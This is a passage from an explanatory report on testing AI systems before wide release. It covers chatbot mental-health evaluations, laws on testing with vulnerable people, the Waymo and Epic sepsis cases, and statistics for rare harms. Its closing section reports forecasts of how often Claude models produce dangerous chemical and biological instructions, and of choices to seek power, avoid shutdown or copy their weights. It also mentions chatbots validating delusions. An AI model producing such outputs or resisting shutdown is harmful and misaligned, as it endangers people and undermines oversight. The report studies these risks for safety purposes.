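OpenAI partly avoids the problem by selecting difficult conversations instead of susceptible people. For each topic, it built a test of more than 1,000 conversations that were especially likely to produce a bad reply, and used an automated judge to check whether each model's replies met OpenAI's standards. The table compares GPT-5's failure rates on these tests before and after an October 2025 update with the fall in failures that OpenAI estimated for real traffic.

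| Topic | Failures on the hard test | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

The tests got the direction right each time but overstated the improvement on two of the three topics. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the new tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, as the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. Such tests focus on the old models' weaknesses, so almost any replacement will look good by comparison. Both measures also assess only the replies, not how users fared afterwards.

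Clinicians also rated some replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that even people chosen for their ability to notice faults will often disagree about what counts as a fault.

### Simulated patients

A developer can also replace susceptible people with simulated ones, who cannot be harmed. In the simplest design, the simulated user follows a script. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, sent identical messages to three OpenAI models in 14 distressing scenarios designed by a clinical psychologist. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and each model went through every scenario five times. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies on ten-point scales. GPT-5-mini, the newest model, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but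 worse at avoiding harmful advice (9.28 against 9.70). The gap between the models was much larger at critical moments than on average. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

This is an easy way to check whether a new version has become worse at something. But a scripted user sends the same next message whatever the model replies, so the test can't show whether a reply would have calmed a real user or made her worse. The scores also fit poorly with what real users reported. Thousands of people protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, many of them because its successors seemed cold, yet the judge's scores showed no significant difference in empathy between the three models. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. But the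 scores may not measure what those users valued, and only a study with real users could settle the question.

To base their scenarios more firmly on real harm, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. The researchers ran these on four models, producing 157,054 turns of conversation. Of the replies that GPT-5-mini rated, it classed 37% as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

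The 37% figure combines results from four models, and every simulated user was getting worse by design, because the messages followed clinical descriptions of how each condition develops. It therefore doesn't estimate how often chatbots harm susceptible people. The judge also saw each exchange without the conversation before it, although the paper argues that harm builds over many turns. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was also one of the four models tested, so the scenarios may have been easier or harder for it than for the others. Comparisons within the study are more useful. For example, the models tended to do worse with elderly users, which gives a developer a reason to include older people in an early stage with real users.

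Steenstra and colleagues went further by simulating patients who react to the conversation. A separate language model played each of 15 patients with alcohol problems and tracked qualities such as hopelessness and confidence as the conversation went on. Over 369 therapy sessions with six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character AI, some agents validated delusions and some failed to respond properly to a risk of suicide. Simulated patients whose state carries over between sessions can in principle reveal slow harms that scripted conversations would not.

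However, the simulated patient's hopelessness is a score generated by a language model. A rise in the score means the model predicts that such a reply would make a patient more hopeless, and that prediction may be wrong. The objection that nothing really happens to human role-players also applies to simulated patients. Nine people, including mental health professionals and AI engineers, assessed the study's dashboard, but their approval is evidence that the tool is usable, not that it predicts harm. To find out whether it predicts harm, researchers would need to test the same system on simulated and real patients and compare the results.

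### The case for and against susceptible volunteers

According to Wang and colleagues, recent work on auditing algorithms calls for involving affected people early and throughout the process. They can be involved without being exposed to the system. People who have lived through psychosis, for example, can help choose outcome measures or read transcripts. They would face very little risk, and a company has no good reason to leave them out.

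Exposing susceptible people early is harder to defend, but it could let the developer find a harm while it affects few people. If 1,500 susceptible volunteers try a new chatbot that harms 1 in 500 of them, about three people will suffer. If the developer discovers the harm only after general release, and it affects 1 user in 10,000, a service with 800 million users could harm 80,000.

The objection to starting with the people most easily harmed is that they would bear the risk for everyone. A volunteer who relapsed could lose her job and spend months in hospital, while most of the benefit would go to others. The people a company can most easily recruit may also be the least able to refuse. For example, a man might sign up for a free AI companion because of the same loneliness that puts him at risk. Drug companies mostly avoid this problem by starting with healthy volunteers, who also can't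 usually expect any medical benefit but are less likely to be seriously harmed.

Consent partly answers the objection. A woman with bipolar disorder can understand the risk when she is well, and excluding her because of her diagnosis would be patronising. But if the chatbot contributes to a manic episode, she may insist on continuing when she should stop. She could agree in advance to let a relative or clinician end her participation, though this works only if that person is paying attention.

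Close supervision by clinicians would make serious injury less likely, but it would also hide some of the risk. A clinician who steps in at the first sign of trouble prevents the outcome the stage was meant to detect, and users after general release will have no such clinician. Screening out people who are acutely ill also makes the stage safer but less likely to reveal harm. The company can recover some of the lost information by counting every intervention as an adverse event. Even so, a responsibly run stage will tend to understate the risk to susceptible people, so the company shouldn't take a result with no adverse events as proof of safety.

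Simulated users should go before real ones, since they can expose crude faults without hurting anybody. The danger is that a company will stop testing there because the simulation went well.

The most convincing reply is that the same group stands to benefit. Steenstra and colleagues cite estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults and 5.4 million young people already use general-purpose language models for their mental health. Many of them will use the next version whether or not anyone like them has tried it first. Two hundred informed volunteers monitored by clinicians seem a much better first group than the 5,600 people a random 1% test might reach without warning. This reply holds only if the company would release the system even without this test, and would change or abandon it after a bad result. It doesn't justify testing a feature the volunteers have nothing to gain from, such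 as a voice designed to keep people talking.

A sensible order would be experts and simulated patients, then a small group of adults with no known susceptibility, then susceptible adult volunteers, and finally a random share of the public. Children are hard to place in this order. They cannot give full consent for themselves, but if a company leaves them out of every test and then lets them use the product, it only delays their exposure.

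### What the law requires

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test *high-risk* AI systems on real people in real-world conditions before selling the systems or putting them into service. The high-risk category covers a list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The tests can take place outside *regulatory sandboxes*, which are test programmes that a public authority supervises.

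The company must first get each person's freely given, informed consent. *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company to explain, among other things, the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. It also lets people refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and the company must tell them how to request the reversal of a decision the system made about them. Article 60 also requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and limits a test to six months, with a possible extension of six more. Someone with a serious mental illness may well count as disabled, but a recently bereaved adult probably wouldn't, even though a companion chatbot might easily harm her too.

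Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new testing provisions began to apply. For another group of products, including machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests, under a plan that the company and an authority agree on. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

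These rules don't cover much of the staged deployment of chatbots. A general companion chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, and an A/B test on a product already on the market doesn't count as a test before sale. A company could therefore run most of the companion schedule described earlier without having to get consent under Article 61, although data-protection and consumer law would still apply.

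American rules on research with human subjects have a similar gap. The main one, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company testing at its own expense whether its product is ready will usually fall outside it. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A trial of a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could therefore need an ethics review first, even though a trial of a similar chatbot sold as a friend would not.

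For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the change would affect the emotions in their posts. It relied on its general terms of use for consent. Two of the researchers had links to Cornell University, but Cornell decided that its ethics board did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

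## When does a result from one group or place hold in another?

A company that starts with susceptible people will see far more harm than it would among the public. To estimate the public's rate it has to *transport* the result, which means using a measurement from one population or setting to estimate the value in another. The simplest way is to sort users into types, measure the harm rate in each type, and reweight those rates by the mix of users expected later:

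later rate = sum over types of (share of later users × rate measured early).

Suppose half of the first group is susceptible. A new chatbot harms 2% of those people and 0.05% of the rest, so the raw rate is 1.03%. If 3% of the public is susceptible, the forecast for the public is 0.03 × 2% + 0.97 × 0.05%, or 0.11%. Among a million users, about 1,100 people would be harmed, compared with more than 10,000 at the raw rate.

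The 3% is also a prediction. The company can use a health survey to estimate how many people are susceptible, but not how many of them will use the chatbot. If they are more likely than other people to use it and make up 6% of users, the forecast rises to 0.17%.

An error in the rate for ordinary users also matters because they suffer 45% of the harm in the first forecast. If their true rate were 0.1% instead of 0.05%, that forecast would be 0.16%, almost as high as if the susceptible share had doubled.

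Reweighting works only if every type of user that matters was present early and the rate within each type stays the same.

### Types that nobody measured

Suppose the early group had no children, but children make up 5% of later users. The adults contribute 0.95 × 0.11%, or about 0.10%, to the overall harm rate. If the chatbot harms 1% of children, the total is 0.15%, and if it harms 4%, the total is 0.30%. The company can't tell from the early data which total to expect.

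If the gate allows a rate of 0.2%, the company can still calculate that the release would fail once the rate among children passed about 1.9%, which is close to the rate among susceptible adults. It can then ask clinicians whether children could plausibly be that vulnerable. Their answer would be a judgement, but using it is better than leaving children out of the calculation, which assumes that they are like the average adult.

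A single type of user can also contain subgroups with different rates. Suppose the 2% rate among susceptible people is an average of 3.8% for those who live alone and 0.2% for those who don't, with equal numbers of each in the early group. If 80% of the susceptible people who come later live alone, their rate will be 3.1%, and the overall rate will be 0.14% instead of the 0.11% the formula gives. The company would miss this difference, even if it applied the formula correctly, because it didn't ask who lived alone. It could divide users into finer types, but each type would contain fewer people, so the estimated rates would be less precise.

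The rate within a type can also change if the clinicians who monitored the early volunteers are no longer there, or if the developer updates the model. Sometimes one user's outcome depends on how many others use the system, and then no reweighting of individual users will give the right answer.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded one city at a time. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and later added Austin and Atlanta. It has repeatedly compared its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by the company's researchers, covers the first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* gives the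 company's next two estimates, and the others come from Waymo's website.

| Driverless miles | Date | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% fewer injury crashes |
| 21 million | September 2024 | 84% fewer airbag crashes |
| 44 million (Phoenix and San Francisco) | December 2024 | 81% fewer injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes |
| 170 million | December 2025 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes |
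| 271 million | June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes |

The early result held up well for one based on so little data. The paper's injury rate was 0.6 per million miles, and by June 2026 the rate was 0.67. The paper's rate implies only about four crashes in 7.1 million miles, which would fit a true rate from about 0.15 to 1.4 per million. One crash more or fewer made a visible difference, and 9to5Google (2023) reported that the first version of the paper had a rate of 0.41 and a reduction of 85%. The totals are cumulative, but the first 7.1 million miles make up less than 3% of the latest total, so the agreement doesn't come just from counting the same data twice.

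The series may be less smooth than it looks in the table. In a worked example on its website, Waymo uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human one, but the company may have used a different benchmark there.

The figures by city are a better test of whether a result from one place holds in another. By June 2026, the three older cities together had about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, Austin and Atlanta would have had 20 such crashes in their 30 million miles, and they had about 18. This check is retrospective, since the older cities' totals include recent driving, but a forecast for the newer cities based on the older ones would have done well.

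Forecasts based on percentage reductions would have been less accurate than forecasts based on Waymo's plain injury rates. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, whereas the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there. Applying the same 90% reduction to Los Angeles would have predicted a rate of 0.25, less than a third of the actual figure. Predicting 0.67 again would have been much closer. A chatbot developer entering a new country also has to choose between a relative measure, such as "half as many bad replies as the old model", and an absolute one, such as "one bad reply in 10,000", and the two can lead to quite different forecasts.

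In a new city, the company also has to decide how much weight to give the first few local results. Actuaries use *credibility weighting* for this:

estimate = *Z* × local rate + (1 − *Z*) × rate elsewhere,

where *Z* rises from 0 towards 1 as local data build up. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to insuring driverless cars that move into new areas. With *Z* at one half, Austin's 0.52 and the older cities' 0.68 would give an estimate of 0.60.

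### Who produced the figures

Waymo wrote the comparisons itself, and its choices affect the results. It weights each part of a city in the human benchmark by how much its own cars drive there. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

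The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own. The check was not fully independent, because Waymo voluntarily supplied the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

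IIHS also found more variation between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Of the three older cities, San Francisco has the worst result in the IIHS comparison but the best in Waymo's injury figures. The two comparisons count different crashes, and Waymo's cars can avoid serious collisions in a city while still having many minor ones there.

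The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, many of which have automatic braking. This answers a good part of critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the results mostly show how well automatic braking works (summarised in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

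These results don't cover conditions that Waymo's cars have rarely encountered. The figures leave out freeways, where the company has driven few miles, and none of the five cities gets much snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems at construction sites, according to *Data* (2026), a news report on its Phoenix record. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

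### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta were stopping for school buses and then driving on while the lights still flashed. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a software feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles could send a car forward while it was rightly waiting for a school bus. The recall documents date the fault to a software release on 20 August 2025.

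Waymo finished updating its cars in November and recalled more than 3,000 of them in December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 school bus violations by late January, some of them after the update. One of the later cases had a different cause, according to investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). On 12 January a car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles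 over school bus safety violations* (2026).

At the time of the recall, Waymo knew of no collisions that the fault had caused, so the fault would not have shown in its crash rates. More miles would not have helped unless a car had eventually hit a child. The violations were discovered in Austin because the district's buses carried cameras and the district reported what they recorded. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the related criticism that published safety totals can play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

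The recall documents point to the software as the cause, though expansion may also have exposed a weakness that had not appeared in earlier cities. If the fault began in August 2025, the years of good driving in Phoenix before then were evidence about a version that didn't have it.

### The Epic sepsis model

The electronic health records company Epic sells American hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, so a good warning could save lives. The first version of the model was a statistical formula with the same fixed weights at every hospital.

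In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients and found it considerably less accurate than Epic had reported. Results at other hospitals varied widely. The usual measure of accuracy is the *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent results for the first version ranged from 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which makes the model a reasonable guide.

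*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests of several Epic models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments, and found that, like the sepsis model, they generally did worse in practice than Epic's own figures suggested.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The lowest of these is about equal to the best result for the first version. Local training probably explains some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis it learned to predict, and the two versions were tested in different hospitals.

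Even the new version raised many false alarms, and its performance still differed considerably between institutions. The share of alerts that are false also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of its alerts will be right, but in one where 2% do, only 14% will be. The model is equally accurate in both hospitals for patients with sepsis and for patients without it, so the second condition for reweighting holds, and a manager who knew the local sepsis rate could have forecast the drop. But a nurse who finds that six alerts in seven are false may well start to ignore them, and then patients with sepsis will benefit less than the manager would expect from the accuracy figures.

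### Why Waymo's results carried over better

In social science, *external validity* is the question of whether a finding holds outside the original study. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides it into four parts: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For an AI system, the treatment is the system as people get it, including its version, tools and safeguards. The context is everything about the setting that changes how the system affects people.

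Reweighting can adjust only for differences between populations, and only for characteristics that varied in the early data. A developer whose early stage included some rain can give rain more weight when predicting risk in a wetter city. But if that stage included no snow, the developer has no rate for snow to reweight, and Egami and Hartman would treat snow as a matter of context. The developer then needs to either test the system in the new setting or explain convincingly why the setting makes no difference.

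Context is probably the main reason the two cases differ. Waymo brings much of its context to each city, including its own cars, sensors and remote staff, and a red light means the same in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Epic's model works from records of what a particular hospital does, such as nurses' assessments, laboratory results and drugs given. If one hospital orders a certain blood test for nearly everyone and another orders it only for patients who already look ill, the presence of a result means something different in each, and a formula with fixed weights cannot adjust for the difference.

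The treatment also differs more between hospitals than between cities, because a sepsis alert does nothing until someone acts on it, while a Waymo car brakes by itself. But Waymo's software changed many times between 7 million and 271 million miles. Its record is therefore better evidence that the company can keep its cars safe through updates than that any one version would be safe in a new place. The school-bus fault shows that an update can still go wrong.

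Waymo counted injuries, a direct measure of harm, while Epic's AUC is a surrogate for whether its tool saves patients. This limits the comparison between the two, because an AUC alone doesn't prove that patients were harmed or helped. Waymo also kept measuring in each city it entered. Hospitals, by contrast, commonly install sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

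A chatbot resembles both cases. Its developer usually runs it centrally and can measure how it behaves in every country, as Waymo can. But it depends on what people choose to tell it, and people in different places may express distress differently, just as hospitals keep records differently. When another business builds the model into its own product, with its own instructions and customers, the case looks much more like Epic's, and the developer's test results are a weak substitute for a local test.

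The developer can prepare for this by making the early stage more varied. It could include three languages instead of one, or several businesses with very different instructions, even if each group is then small. The harm rates may be too uncertain to predict the size of the harm in a fourth language, but if the new model does worse than the old one in all three, it will probably do worse in the fourth. Egami and Hartman treat generalising the direction of an effect as a separate and less demanding goal than generalising its size. Knowing the direction may be enough for a gate that requires the new version to be no worse than the old one, but a gate that sets a maximum harm rate requires an estimate of the size.

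## How rare a harm can a small stage detect or forecast?

The forecasts in the previous section started from a harm rate that the developer had measured. For a rare harm, a small stage often produces no cases, so there is no rate to reweight. The developer can still work out how common the harm could be, and may be able to forecast it from near misses.

### No cases among *n* users

For a harm that strikes users independently at rate *p*, a developer needs about 3/*p* users to have a 95% chance of seeing a case, as explained earlier. The same calculation works in reverse. After *n* users without a case, the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well is the one that gives a clean stage a 5% chance:

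(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for a rare harm, this gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This upper bound is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They give it for groups of more than 30, and it is very accurate for large groups. *The First Positive* (2022) applies it to 13,000 results without a false positive, where the exact bound is 2.9954/*n*.

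If a chatbot causes no serious event among 5,000 users, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000. Among 100 million users, that would mean 60,000 cases. The true number could also be zero, and the developer cannot tell from this stage.

| Users without a single case | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases this allows among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 1.5 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 60,000 |
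| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 300 |

The first row uses the size of the second step in the companion schedule. Recruiting people among whom the harm is more common would make finding no cases more informative, but only about the harms they are susceptible to.

The bound also assumes that the developer would have noticed every case. If the developer would notice only half of them, the bound for 5,000 users doubles to 1 in 833. The bound covers only harms that appear before the stage ends. Counting conversations instead of users can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 5,000 people have 40 conversations each, the rule gives a bound of 1 in 67,000 conversations for a fault that occurs at random across conversations. But if the harm depends on who the user is, the developer has still had only 5,000 chances to see it.

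Laboratory tests have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 1 in 933, or about 1,000 failures a day for a system that performs a million such tasks daily. The paper also cites the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for one kind of misconduct. Such a figure means little without the number of runs.

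Very reliable systems need especially large tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a model with a 99.9% success rate and one with a 99.999% success rate can both look nearly perfect on a benchmark, even though the first fails 100 times as often. To show by plain sampling that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

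A 95% bound is close to a worst case, so treating it as a forecast can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire once people use it in later calculations, and that estimates should include what people already know. Suppose the company's earlier models harmed about 1 user in 20,000, and it gives that record as much weight as 20,000 users of the new model. After 5,000 users without a case, its best estimate would be about 1 in 25,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 8,300. It would then expect 4,000 cases among 100 million users, and probably no more than 12,000. The bound from the 5,000 users alone would be 60,000. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the new model resembles the old ones, which 5,000 users are too few to check.

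*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several bounds together also makes an estimate more pessimistic. If 5,000 users suffer none of five different harms, the five separate bounds add up to 15 in 5,000, or 1 in 333. Counting the five harms as a single category with zero cases gives a bound of 1 in 1,667 for all of them together.

### Looking at the data more than once

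A company running an A/B test seldom waits until the end to look at the results. Suppose it treats a rise in complaints as real if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If it checks every day, random variation has many more chances to pass that threshold. ABtestly, which makes A/B-testing software, simulated tests with no real difference and found that the false alarm rate rose from about 5% with one look to 27.7% with 28 looks.

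Checking results early doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if the team waits for the planned end before acting. But a team watching for harm can't always wait, so it needs a *sequential test*, which uses a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. In a simple version, the team makes three equally spaced checks and stops if any result would arise by chance less than 2.21% of the time. In a simulation in Bytepawn's *Early stopping in A/B testing*, this threshold gave an overall false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

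Suppose the company gives the old and new versions to groups of equal size and receives 100 serious complaints by the first look. If 61 are about the new version and 39 about the old, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The company would stop under the ordinary 5% rule, but under the sequential rule it continues to the second look. If the split is 63 to 37, the probability is about 1%, and the company stops under the sequential rule too.

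Bytepawn also describes the Haybittle–Peto boundary, which uses a threshold of 0.1% at the early looks and 5% at the end. Under this rule, the company would need a split of about 67 to 33 to stop at the first look. The rule is a poor choice for a serious harm, because a false alarm might cause a week's delay, while a missed harm leaves users exposed for the rest of the stage. A company could reasonably accept a false-alarm rate well above 5% to stop sooner.

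Both rules require the company to plan its looks at the data. Spotify's *Peeking Problem* contrasts such plans with *always-valid* methods, which let a team look and stop at any time. freeCodeCamp's *Stop Early Without p-Hacking Using mSPRT and Sequential Testing in Python* traces the idea to Abraham Wald's work of 1945 and an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Ville's result implies that a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. A statistician can therefore place imaginary bets against the claim that the new version is no worse, and stop the stage if the stake ever grows twentyfold. With this method, the company usually needs more data to detect the same harm than it would with a single planned look.

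Repeating a test can also give false reassurance. Suppose a developer tests a model on 5,000 users, sees one serious event, makes a small change, and tries again with 5,000 new people. If the true rate stays at 1 in 1,667, each attempt has a 5% chance of showing no serious events, but the chance that at least one of five attempts shows none is 23%. A developer that reports only the last attempt will make the model look safer than it is.

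### Forecasting from near misses

A developer who only counts failures ignores much of what they could learn from a stage. One query might never produce a harmful answer, while another might produce one in 200 tries on average. If the developer samples one answer to each, both answers will probably be harmless, and the failure count won't show that the queries differ.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that a stage is too small to contain. They begin with each query's *elicitation probability*, written *p* from here on, which is the chance that the query produces a specified undesired output when someone samples it repeatedly. They then convert *p* into a score,

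score = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*. It is −2.0 when *p* is 0.06%, 0 when *p* is 37%, and 4.6 when *p* is 99%.

The forecast relies on a pattern among the highest scores. Let *S*(*q*) be the share of queries that score above *q*. For high scores, Jones and colleagues assume that

log *S*(*q*) = *aq* + *b*,

where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*. Substituting this gives

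log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*.

Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, rearranging gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The top score therefore rises in a straight line with log *n*. The developer fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in its sample and extends the line to the number of queries it expects after release.

The paper's last formula has log *n* − *b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who tested the same method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, write log *n* + *b*.

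The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a set of random values approaches one of three families as the set grows. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share of values above *q* shrinks exponentially as *q* rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel family here, by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, but they don't prove it.

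Suppose the score that one query in 100 exceeds is −2.0, and the score that one in 1,000 exceeds is −1.5. The line then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Top score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

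With only 1,000 queries and one answer to each, the developer would probably have seen no failure. Yet it can forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a failure about once in five tries. The example also confirms the misprint. With *a* at −4.6 and *b* at −13.8, the formula as printed would give a score of 4.0 at 100 queries, where the measured score was −2.0, and 5.5 at 100,000 queries, which is a probability of 99.6%.

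Jones and colleagues use the line for three forecasts. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all queries, such as the 19% above. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 5.4 million queries, so roughly one query in 5.4 million would produce the bad output at least half the time. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once. It can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a bad output. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%.

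### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers ran these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They treated 100 to 1,000 queries as the early stage and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

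They compared the method with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the early scores instead of a line to the top ten. A second set of tests gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying its weights or other important information elsewhere. Each "query" in these tests was one of about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 by a factor of 100.

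| Forecast | Average log error, straight line | Average log error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Power-seeking and similar choices: worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Power-seeking and similar choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

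For dangerous substances, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error that large might mean forecasting one in a billion instead of one in a million. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 early queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and an underestimate could lead a developer to widen a deployment too soon.

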